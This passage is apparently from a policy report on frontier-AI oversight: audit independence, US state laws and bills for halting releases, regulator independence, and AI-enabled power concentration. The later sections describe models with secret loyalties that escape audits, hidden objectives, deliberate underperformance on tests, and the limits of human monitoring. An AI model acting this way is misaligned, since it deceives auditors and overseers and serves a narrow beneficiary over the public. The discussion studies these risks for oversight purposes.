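American legislators have developed licensing further than any other remedy. A House discussion draft called the Great American AI Act would move the government's testing centre out of NIST, keep it within the Commerce Department, and have it license independent verification organisations to audit models. Transformer reports that developers would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. Licensing keeps out incompetent firms, and the threat of losing a licence could deter dishonest ones, but developers could still choose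 the most lenient licensed firm.

The White House Accord has no such requirement. Avani Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, calls this a "giant loophole" in a headline (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). She points out that the Accord does not define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Schellman sells accredited AI audits and would gain business if companies had to buy them, but Desai's description of the Accord is accurate. She also gives the example of a firm that helps design a developer's controls and then assesses them, which a ban on consulting would prevent.

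Having a public body assign auditors would come closer to what worked in Gujarat. The body could match auditors to the risks they understand rather than choose them at random, limit the number of years they spend with one developer, and send a second auditor to repeat part of the work. Its independence would matter, because a government that wanted its national companies to win could assign them lenient auditors.

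Pooled fees work well when auditors are assigned to developers. If each of the six Accord signatories needed a $1 million audit every year, a levy would have to raise about $6 million a year, which the companies could split according to revenue. An auditor would then earn the same whether or not its report pleased the developer.

Government-run assessment removes the commercial conflict of interest, and the EU's AI Office can already test models itself. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision, because governments struggle to hire enough specialists and keep up with new models, and because they do not want one institution to hold all the power over AI oversight. The American testing centre, which has published no assessments of American models since June, illustrates the danger of concentrating that power. But private auditors have no right of access to developers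 unless a law grants it, so they would still depend on governments for legal authority.

The evidence from Gujarat suggests that the most promising combination is a public body that assigns licensed auditors, pays them from a levy and has their work checked. A ban on auditors consulting for the companies they audit is easy to add. The House draft provides only for licensing, which would still let companies choose and pay their own auditors, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat and at Enron.

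### Secrecy, scarce experts and false assurance

Developers reasonably worry that auditors will leak their secrets. An auditor that works for several companies holds information that their rivals and many governments would like to steal. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key and used it to run public models at METR's expense. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information in either case, but it considered both incidents near misses and increased its security spending.

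Other industries let outsiders examine secrets by controlling where and how they do it. Companies that plan to merge use "clean teams", which see both sides' confidential information but take no part in business decisions. AI auditors can likewise work on the developer's premises and devices, as METR's team does at Anthropic. These precautions protect secrets from leaks, but they do not determine how much of the audit report the public may read. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the board, and in some cases a regulator, should receive the full report, and that an arbitrator should settle disputes over redactions. A regulator with the full text could at least check whether a redaction protected a secret or only hid something embarrassing to the developer.

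The shortage of experts is harder to fix. Many of the people who understand frontier models work for the developers or hold shares in them. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, but let recent employees help with narrow technical tasks. They also want to train academics for the work. The usual financial limits are also hard to apply in such a small industry. Rules in other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10 or 15 percent of an audit firm's income. A firm that worked only for the six Accord signatories and earned equal amounts from each would get about 17 percent of its income from each. It would need other clients, or a levy that made the limit unnecessary.

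A bad audit may be worse than none if it persuades customers and legislators to stop worrying. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Companies make few claims about loss of control that are precise enough to prove or disprove, and a model may do well on an alignment test because its training taught it to pass such tests. Cotra's objection applies most strongly to broad verdicts, such as "the risk is low". An auditor can already verify that a company ran a test on a certain date or kept a filter switched on.

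Auditors could reduce the risk of false assurance by refusing to give an opinion when they lack evidence. Financial auditors do this when a client withholds records, and investors treat the refusal as a serious warning. Brundage and colleagues propose that AI auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company denies them access without a good reason. Few AI auditors could do that today, because a developer that dislikes the conclusion can end the audit.

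## American laws and bills on frontier AI

In the United States, outside auditors can examine an AI developer only if the developer agrees or a law requires it. In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require such audits. California and New York already had laws that make developers publish their safety practices. None of these laws lets an official stop a release. Several proposals in Congress would, and the Commerce Department has already used export law to hold back two models.

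### What the three states require

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The heaviest duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report on each new frontier model at release, and tell the state about serious incidents. California normally gives them 15 days to report an incident, and New York gives them 72 hours.

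| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits a year later |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
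| Outside audits | Not required | Not required | Required |
| Power to stop a release | None | None | None |
| Enforced so far | Apparently no fines | Not yet in force | Not yet in force |

The Illinois dates come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and the penalties from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. New York's legislature originally passed a stricter bill, which would have banned releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to replace the ban with rules close to California's.

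The fines are small for the companies they cover. A developer with yearly revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million in about 26 minutes. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, notes that New York and Illinois also expressly bar private lawsuits over violations, so only the attorney general can act on them.

An early dispute over SB 53 showed how hard a developer's own framework can be to enforce. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. The requirement, which OpenAI had written itself, was ambiguously worded. OpenAI replied that it applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods, and that this one could not.

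Much therefore depends on how California's officials apply the law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that their choices will affect AI governance elsewhere. Its co-authors include Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of Anthropic's trustees.

### Holding back models without an AI law

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Under export law, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology can count as an export even inside the United States. A company that cannot check its users' nationality may therefore have to block all users.

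Six days later, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked the department about its legal authority, technical evaluations and review process. They feared a significant new precedent (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). Transformer reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on reopening access.

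OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, at the government's request. It could legally have refused, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that this formalised government approval of releases.

The government thus already has some power to order a halt, but no statute sets a safety standard for using it or a deadline for a decision. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also exempts export orders from the usual court review of agency action, so a developer would struggle to challenge one, although it could still bring constitutional claims.

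### Proposals from Congress and from developers

In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a nearly 300-page draft of the Great American AI Act. Their narrower FRONTIER Act followed on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and shows the bill pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

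Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, but Obernolte did not formally join the new version. Two rival proposals appeared in early December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare all three in *The strongest AI bills yet* and consider the SAFE AI Act draft the strongest.

| Proposal | Who tests or audits | Who can stop a model | Backers and status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | Commerce Department | Trahan; not passed |
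| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Commerce Department, by refusing approval | Democratic senator Adam Schiff; announced 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce Secretary | Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Republican Celeste Maloy; discussion draft |
| OpenAI's June blueprint | Government testing centre, plus private auditors | Nobody | Company proposal |
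| Anthropic's June framework | Testing modelled on aviation | Government | Company proposal |
| Anthropic's leaked bill | Evaluators who need no licence | A court, if the government shows imminent catastrophic risk | Anthropic was revising it in October |

The July version of the FRONTIER Act has the most detailed halting procedure. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending above $10 billion over three years would have to retain a verification organisation. If the organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. Breaking a suspension order could cost $10 million per violation per day, or about 18 percent of daily revenue for a developer earning $20 billion a year.

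The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office also describes this procedure as the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This limit would have prevented officials from improvising another procedure for this purpose, but they could still have cited other grounds, such as keeping technology from a foreign rival.

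Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, and the Alliance for a Better Future supported the July bill in statements carried by Capitol Releases. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* criticizes the bill for letting officials raise the computing threshold for a frontier model but not lower it. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing, those models would fall outside the law. Hashim and colleagues note that the revised version has no binding federal safety standards.

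The SAFE AI Act would require models to meet government standards and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The testing centre could also limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research. Most of the act would take effect after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. Maloy, its only Republican backer, said that companies building the most powerful systems should "show they've done their homework" before the systems are widely used (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

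In June, OpenAI proposed mandatory testing of models before release but no power to block them (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Eight days later, Anthropic proposed letting the government block or reverse releases that failed tests.

The confidential bill that Politico published in October suggests that Anthropic was by then promoting weaker legislation in Congress. Safety advocates criticised the bill, according to The Next Web, and Anthropic promised to rewrite the section on state law because its wording was "not precise enough".

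*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a separate, bipartisan bill that would require developers to maintain the technical ability to slow or shut down their most powerful systems. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use that ability. The technical requirement matters because a developer may be unable to carry out such an order, as OpenAI's failed automatic shutdown in September shows.

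None of these bills is likely to pass soon. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors must then reintroduce any bill that has not passed. Democrats will control the new Congress, but President Trump opposes federal legislation on AI safety, and overriding a veto requires a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

### One release under two designs

Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 March and wants to release it on 1 April, when it expects to start earning $10 million a day in profit. The evaluator should finish by 31 March. By then one test suggests that the model could help someone design a dangerous virus, but the other results are inconclusive. The evaluator needs another 30 days.

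If the law requires approval before release, as the MONITOR Act would, the developer must persuade the regulator that the model is safe enough. The model stays off the market if the evaluation is inconclusive, or if it is late and the statute doesn't provide for automatic approval. The delay costs the developer $300 million in profit, and customers go without the model for a month.

Under the design in Anthropic's leaked bill, the developer can release on 1 April unless the government persuades a court that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, so inconclusive results favour the developer. The public bears the risk for the extra 30 days, plus however long the government needs to win its case. If the developer has published the model's weights, a later order cannot remove the copies people have already downloaded.

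A delay is worthwhile if the harm it can be expected to prevent exceeds its cost. With *p* for the probability that the delay prevents a catastrophe, *H* for the harm and *D* for the cost of delay, the condition is

*p* × *H* > *D*.

If the harm would be $1 billion, the damage threshold for a catastrophic incident under SB 53, the delay is worthwhile only if *p* is above 30 percent. For a pandemic costing $100 billion, *p* only needs to be above 0.3 percent. These calculations omit the model's value to its customers, and including it would raise both percentages.

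Civil courts usually decide whether a claim is more likely true than not. The government would have to prove a *risk*, so it might not need to show that a catastrophe is more than 50 percent likely. A judge might accept a 1 percent chance of a pandemic, or reject it as speculation. Proving that the risk is "imminent" would be harder. A model that cut the time needed to make a biological weapon from five years to one could be extremely dangerous without threatening anyone this month.

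American law already uses both designs. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and wait, usually 30 days, and the government must go to court to block the deal. New drugs now need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the agency objected. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere, and in 1962 Congress began requiring approval before a new drug could be sold.

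An important advantage of the court design is that officials cannot punish a company they dislike by leaving its application unanswered. The July FRONTIER Act offered a compromise in which the Secretary could issue a provisional order for up to 45 days, but had to justify it at a quick hearing if the developer demanded one. In the example, an order issued on 1 April could last until mid-May, long enough for the evaluator to finish. But the Secretary would first need a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk, so unfinished tests alone would not be enough.

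OpenAI's blueprint would let the developer release the model if the evaluator missed its deadline, and even a bad result delivered on time could not block the release. Khan concludes that the requirement would be binding only to the extent that the testing centre could keep up. A developer could also benefit from answering the evaluator's questions slowly, so any law with a deadline should pause it while the evaluator waits for information from the developer.

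### Whether Congress can shield a regulator from the president

The US Constitution says little about dismissing officials. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court held that the president could dismiss a postmaster without the Senate's consent. Nine years later, in *Humphrey's Executor*, it let Congress protect members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from dismissal except for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Court reasoned that their work resembled that of legislators and judges. Congress relied on this precedent to create many other independent commissions.

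The Court later narrowed the exception. According to Ballotpedia, it struck down removal protections at the consumer finance bureau in *Seila Law* (2020) and at the housing finance agency in *Collins* (2021). Each agency had a single head, so protections for commissions seemed safe until June 2026, when the Court sided with the president 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the FTC. According to the broadcaster Michigan Public, Chief Justice John Roberts wrote, "If anything more is left of Humphrey's, the Court overrules it."

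According to DLA Piper (2026), the majority based its reasoning on the Constitution, which gives the president executive power and the duty to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency* explains that the ruling covers the heads of all agencies that exercise executive power. Giving an AI regulator several commissioners instead of one director would therefore no longer protect its independence.

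The ruling changes less for a regulator inside the Commerce Department, because presidents have always been able to dismiss the Secretary. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would issue halting orders and appoint the under secretary who licenses verification organisations. The president could dismiss a Secretary for stopping a favoured company's model or for refusing to stop a critic's model.

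Congress might still be able to protect some lower-ranking officials from removal. The Court has long allowed this for certain officers, whom it described in *Seila Law* as having limited duties and no policymaking role. An under secretary who writes rules would probably not qualify. A chief evaluator who only tested models and published the results would have a better chance, though the Court could extend *Slaughter* to that post.

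Another possibility is to put the evaluator under Congress. The head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, serves for 15 years, and the president cannot dismiss them. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that an officer whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws. An evaluator set up like the GAO could therefore examine models and report its findings, but could not fine a developer or block a release. The July FRONTIER Act gives the GAO a smaller task, which is to report every year on whether verification organisations are independent of the industry.

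The choice between approval and emergency orders also affects how much a president can do unnoticed. If the law relied on emergency orders and the Secretary ignored a dangerous model, the public would have little recourse, because courts rarely force an agency to take enforcement action. Under an approval system, the same inaction would keep the model off the market. To help a favoured company, an official would have to sign an approval, which journalists and Congress could question.

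State attorneys general are a more direct safeguard because the president cannot dismiss them. The July FRONTIER Act would let those who opt in sue developers for breaking its rules on transparency, audits and verification. They can also enforce their own states' laws, unless Congress overrides those laws.

### When federal law should replace state law

Trump has called for "one Federal Standard" in place of 50 sets of state rules. An executive order in December 2025 aimed to create one, but only Congress can enact a statute that overrides state law. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, argues that such a statute will require a bipartisan compromise.

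The Great American AI Act would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares this provision with existing state rules. The bill drew opposition from left and right. Consumer group Public Citizen called the draft "a disastrous proposal", and Republican congressman Chip Roy called federal override of state laws a "non-starter", according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the bill the best federal framework yet proposed, but harmful overall because of the override.

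The July FRONTIER Act limited its override of state law to outside auditing, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. Those are the main subjects of the three state laws, and Trahan's summary lists all three laws as targets. The newer congressional proposals all leave stronger state laws in place.

Supporters of override have a reasonable case. A developer sells the same model in every state, so conflicting rules could cost money without making anyone safer. States also lack the classified information and specialist laboratories that some tests require. But the three existing laws impose similar duties, and a developer can meet both reporting deadlines by meeting the shorter one. Davis Wright Tremaine concludes that these laws have already created a national standard in practice.

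The timing of a federal override of state laws matters at least as much as its breadth. Khan warns that Congress can cancel state laws with a single sentence of legislation, while federal testing methods, definitions and qualified auditors may take years to develop. She compares this with a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later.

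If the July FRONTIER Act had taken effect on 1 January 2027 and immediately overridden the state laws, the under secretary would have had until the end of June to write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks and the licensing rules. Officials would then have had to license verification organisations, and developers would have had to hire them. Meanwhile, California could no longer have fined a developer for breaking its own safety framework. The Act would have overridden New York's duties on the day they were due to begin, and Illinois's audit requirement a year before it was due to start. If the federal rules had come late, nobody could have enforced either those rules or the state laws.

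The SAFE AI Act avoids this gap despite its 18-month delay, because state laws would continue to apply. If Congress still wants a single national standard, it could end each state duty only when the matching federal duty is in force. For instance, California's incident reporting duty would end when a federal office began receiving the reports, and Illinois's audit duty would end when developers had to hire federally licensed auditors. Congress should write these conditions into the statute rather than let the Commerce Secretary certify that the federal system is ready, because an administration that dislikes state regulation could certify it too early.

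## How AI could concentrate power

American laws and bills on frontier AI mostly guard against models that help criminals or escape their developers' control. But a model could pass every safety test and still be dangerous because it obeys one person too well. Here, concentrated power means that so few people control advanced AI, or gain control through it, that ordinary checks no longer bind them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), from the research group Forethought, gives the most detailed account of how this could happen.

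### Why rulers have needed other people

A ruler needs soldiers, tax officials and engineers to govern, and any of them can refuse an order, carry it out slowly or tell a journalist about it. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, and his deputy also refused. A third official obeyed, but the public outcry forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor.

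A coup can succeed with few active participants. Davidson and colleagues cite the 60 troops who deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and the ten soldiers who carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Such coups succeed only if the rest of the army stands aside. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) draws on research showing that whether military units comply depends partly on visible signs of who is in control and whom others will support. The August 1991 coup in Moscow collapsed partly because units refused to storm the parliament building.

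AI that did the work of soldiers and officials could remove a check on power, because the people who might have refused orders would no longer be there. Some governments divide armed force among rival organisations so that no commander controls enough of it to seize power. That division would offer much less protection if the organisations all relied on copies of the same model.

People's refusal to cooperate does not always protect the public. OpenAI's staff, for example, reversed their board's dismissal of Sam Altman by threatening to leave. But a leader who needs many people's cooperation must at least persuade them.

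Davidson and colleagues identify three ways in which AI could remove that need. They assume AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as strategy, hacking and weapons development. They did not think such AI existed in 2025. They call the risk "alarmingly high" but do not quantify it or say how many leaders would try to seize power.

### An AI workforce loyal to one person

A leader could replace people with AI systems that openly put his or her orders first. This would take four steps:

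1. AI becomes good enough to replace staff in an army, a government or a company.
2. The leader has it deployed there, perhaps hurriedly during a war or another emergency.
3. Its instructions rank the leader's orders above the law, or do not settle which comes first.
4. Courts, legislators and other officials cannot change the instructions or switch the system off in time.

The third step could happen without anyone plotting it. In one of the report's scenarios, a military trains robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but gives them no clear guidance on what to do when the two conflict. Writing that guidance is hard because leaders have legitimate authority, an AI system may lack the context to judge whether an order is legal, and even the courts and the legislature may disagree in a constitutional crisis. An army would also be reluctant to buy a weapon that might refuse a lawful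 order.

Davidson and colleagues want AI systems to follow the law, and they want orders to military AI to pass through several officials so that no one person controls enough force for a coup. Spreading command among people is the safer protection because it does not depend on a machine interpreting the constitution correctly.

An overseer would have to see the system's full instructions and know who can change them and who can issue orders. It would also need the results of tests in which the leader gives an unlawful order, and a count of the people still in posts where they could refuse one.

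### Loyalties hidden inside a model

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a model as having a secret loyalty if it advances a particular person's or organisation's interests without disclosing this to its users or auditors. The beneficiary could be a company executive, an official or a foreign state.

Someone with control over training would first have to build a hidden loyalty into the model, and the colleagues who review the work would have to miss it or take part. The model would then have to pass outside tests, and an important institution would have to deploy it. If the developer also used the model to build its successors, the model could give them the same loyalty without further human help.

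*A research agenda for secret loyalties* describes some experimental evidence for the testing step. Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained openly available models to favour someone under specific conditions, and auditors with realistic access could not distinguish these models from normal ones by querying them. Asking the models directly never revealed the loyalty, even when the auditors knew roughly what form it took. These loyalties were narrow and far simpler than those of a model that plans flexibly on someone's behalf, so the experiment is better evidence that audits can fail than that anyone could build such a model.

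Grok, a model deployed by xAI, showed seemingly similar behaviour when it looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering some politically sensitive questions. The company said this was unintended and happened because the model could identify xAI as its maker. Even if that is right, the same behaviour would matter a great deal in a system that advised ministers.

In a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, teams with access to a model's training data found its hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. An overseer would therefore need the training data, the code and a record of who changed them. It would also have to confirm that the model in use is the one it examined, and avoid relying on the developer's own AI for these checks, since that AI could share the model's hidden loyalty.

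### Exclusive access to the strongest AI

A small group could also gain power by having much better AI than everyone else. For this to happen, one developer would have to get far ahead of its rivals and keep its best models to itself, and access within the company would have to narrow to a few people. Executives could justify restricting access on security grounds, or AI could replace the researchers who used to need access. The remaining users could ask the models for political strategy, hacking or weapons designs that nobody else could match.

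Whether one developer could pull far ahead depends largely on what happens when AI does AI research. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use *r*, the returns to research effort, to describe whether a growing AI workforce can outpace the rising difficulty of finding new ideas once AI does all the research. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1.

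The central estimates that Chan and colleagues cite for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed the research, AI progress would become ten times faster than today within about a year and a half. Chan and colleagues call the uncertainty substantial, and a shortage of computing power for experiments could prevent the acceleration. Davidson and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic helped write the paper, so it is not independent support for the coup argument.

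To detect exclusive access, an overseer would have to know, before release, what a developer's best internal model can do, who can use a version without safeguards, and how much computing power each of those people gets. Release-day reports come too late, and a developer could understate the model's abilities. A secretly loyal model could even do badly on tests on purpose if whoever it serves asked it to.

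### A company, a government or both

A chief executive controls training and internal use, and so is best placed to make a model secretly loyal to him or her. But companies do not have armies or the power to make law, and a government can tax them, break them up or arrest their executives. A chief executive would probably have to gain influence over government systems or armed forces before seizing power. Davidson and colleagues also describe a scenario in which a company builds factories and robots so quickly that it could make its own weapons before a slow antitrust case ended.

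A head of government already has an army, police, emergency powers and a claim to people's obedience, but usually has to get AI models from a company. That company can refuse, as Anthropic did over mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* summarises research finding that elected leaders who remove checks on their own power now erode democracy more often than classic coups do. AI could make this easier, because governments have many legal powers that they rarely use for lack of staff. A leader could, for example, use cheap AI investigators to examine every opponent's taxes in detail while leaving allies alone.

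If an AI company and a government act together to concentrate power, the company provides the models and the government provides force, secrecy and legal cover. This is the hardest case for an outsider to detect, because the officials who should investigate the company now share a goal with it, and the company no longer has a reason to refuse the government.

A single national AI project would come closest to this arrangement. Davidson and colleagues warn that no rival would have the skill to check its models for hidden loyalties, and that one flaw could affect every government system built on them. They acknowledge that centralising development could reduce racing between companies and protect models from theft, but advise against it unless necessary to reduce other risks.

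### Slower and legal routes

Power can also concentrate through ordinary business. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88 percent of companies' use of language models through programming interfaces. The estimate comes from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, and excludes consumer use and firms that run models on their own machines. Three competing companies pose less danger than one, but if any of them fails or changes its terms, many customers are affected at once.

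Customers may struggle to leave an AI supplier. According to a Brookings essay, a few firms control the models, the cloud computing that runs them and much of the software that connects them to other products, so newcomers get "innovation by permission". A ministry that ran its benefits system on one supplier's model could find it hard to fine that supplier or switch to another. Its officials might still sign each decision while the system determined which options they saw.

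Companies can use their wealth to influence AI regulation. In August 2025, backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. Anthropic later gave $20 million to a group that supports stricter rules. This spending is legal and the companies disagree, but voters may end up choosing between positions that AI companies have paid to promote.

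Governments could become dependent on the companies too. Governments that rely on oil revenue often become less accountable to their citizens because they need less tax from them. Davidson and colleagues suggest that taxes on AI companies could have the same effect if AI took over much of the work that people now do.

### Which premises already hold

Evidence from 2026 supports the premises about AI companies much better than those about governments and armies.

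| Premise | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI does much of a developer's work | Holds for coding: AI writes over 90 percent of the code added at Anthropic |
| The strongest AI is in use inside companies before release | Holds |
| People see little of what internal AI does | Holds: they review less than 0.01 percent of it |
| AI makes the major decisions at developers | Does not hold yet |
| Hidden loyalties can escape audits | Holds for narrow loyalties in experiments |
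| One developer is far ahead of all others | Does not hold |
| AI has replaced most soldiers and officials | Does not hold |

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, by Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at Apollo Research (2026), is the source of most of the company figures. Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August. AI led 26 percent of its research and development work that month, up from under 1 percent in February. "Led" means that AI completed most of a task from a general request while people supervised and approved the result. OpenAI's research staff used 5.7 days of agent work for every day of human work.

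Human review has not kept up with the volume of AI use at Anthropic. The company's monitoring software flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million. People read about 50 of them, or at most one transcript in a million. This estimate covers only the company's most-used internal platform.

A small organisation can already direct a very large AI workforce. OpenAI had about 10,000 coordinated agents work for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that one person would need roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read everything the agents wrote. A computer could check the proof, but no similar check exists for political advice or a decision about what to research next.

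Senior people at AI companies still decide whether to start a large training run or release a model. These decisions are the main remaining opportunity for a human to refuse, and Pistillo and colleagues expect companies to begin delegating them to AI soon. Most of the available information comes from the companies, which choose what to publish and how to measure it.

### Whether AI will disperse power instead

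AI capability may spread too quickly for anyone to monopolise it. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that openly available models lag the best closed ones by only four months. Davidson and colleagues list other reasons to expect more competition. Four groups trained the most expensive models in the two decades to 2020, and more than twenty did afterwards. The computing power needed for a given level of performance also falls about threefold a year.

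This is good evidence against a monopoly today, but a four-month lag would be a larger lead if progress accelerated. At ten times today's pace, four months would bring as much progress as 40 months do now. Followers might also catch up faster, and nobody knows which effect would be larger. A follower with its own model might also lack the computers to run 30,000 copies of it.

Open models help least against a head of government, because if a supplier refuses to remove its model's safeguards, officials could train an open model to obey them. Wider access also gives dangerous abilities to more people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that neither concentration nor diffusion is automatically safe, and that the outcome depends on accountability and on whether people can contest decisions.

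Others doubt that AI will change institutions quickly enough to produce these dangers. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving fast and strong models to remain widely available, but argue that the pace of human and organisational change will determine how fast AI affects society. Two of them had argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that adoption in safety-critical fields lags decades behind invention. In *AI as Social Technology*, from the same institute, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi also reject the idea of a "truly post-human bureaucracy". They compare AI to markets and bureaucracies, which reorganise relations among people without making them unnecessary.

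Slow adoption may limit how far AI can concentrate power in armies and ministries, where procurement takes years and experienced staff know things that no manual contains. AI companies can adopt it faster. At Anthropic, the share of work led by AI rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months. Kapoor and colleagues note that expert reviewers rejected research papers written by frontier agents, which suggests that open-ended research is still harder for AI than tasks with checkable answers. Even so, slow adoption protects the public only while leaders accept it. A war could shorten procurement, and a president who wanted fewer officials able to refuse orders would welcome replacing them with AI.

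A strong regulator could also concentrate power. Chan and colleagues give the example of a government that slows research at every company except one it favours. This danger is realistic in the United States, where the president can now dismiss the heads of regulatory agencies at will. A regulator that can only stop models is less dangerous than one that can use them, because it has no AI workforce of its own. But if it stops them selectively, it can create the monopoly it was supposed to prevent. This risk is a good reason to keep inspectors from directing AI development and to let companies appeal. It is not a good reason to leave developers unsupervised, since that would leave the power with them.

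### Evidence that product-safety rules do not require

Product-safety rules ask whether a model could harm people when someone uses or misuses it. To detect concentrated power, overseers would also need to know who controls AI that may never become a product. Chan and colleagues find that current reporting laws either do not adequately cover the use of AI in AI research or do not specify what companies must report. Overseers would need evidence of five kinds:

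- Command: who can give orders to internal AI, who can use versions without safeguards, and how much computing power each person controls.
- Instructions: the full text that governs internal and government models, including whose orders prevail in a conflict and any exceptions for particular people.
- Origin: who changed the training data and code, who approved the changes, and which earlier models helped build the new one.
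- Human decisions: which decisions only people may make, and any case in which an AI agent made one anyway.
- Dependence: which public bodies rely on a single supplier, and how long they would need to replace it.

A written rule that people make the final decision is weak evidence of human control, because a tired manager may approve whatever an AI agent proposes. Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting flawed proposals and measuring how many the human decision-makers reject. American airport security uses a similar test, projecting images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays.

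Voluntary access has not produced all of this evidence. During METR's assessment of research automation at Anthropic, a planned check of how much computing power the company devoted to safety was dropped. Pistillo and colleagues want CAISSI to write a reporting standard and outside examiners to verify what companies submit. But CAISSI answers to the president, so it would be badly placed to investigate a president's own use of AI. Davidson and colleagues would send the information to several recipients at once, including legislators from all major parties, independent auditors and a significant number of the developer's own employees.

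## Who checks governments that use AI

Governments use AI to fight wars, gather intelligence, guard borders and decide who receives benefits. The EU AI Act and the American rules for federal agencies leave out much of this work, especially in defence and intelligence. Courts, legislatures and other older oversight bodies cover some of what is left out. In the United States, two of these bodies, the inspectors general and a civil liberties board, have been weaker since President Trump dismissed many of their leaders in January 2025.

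### What the main rules leave out

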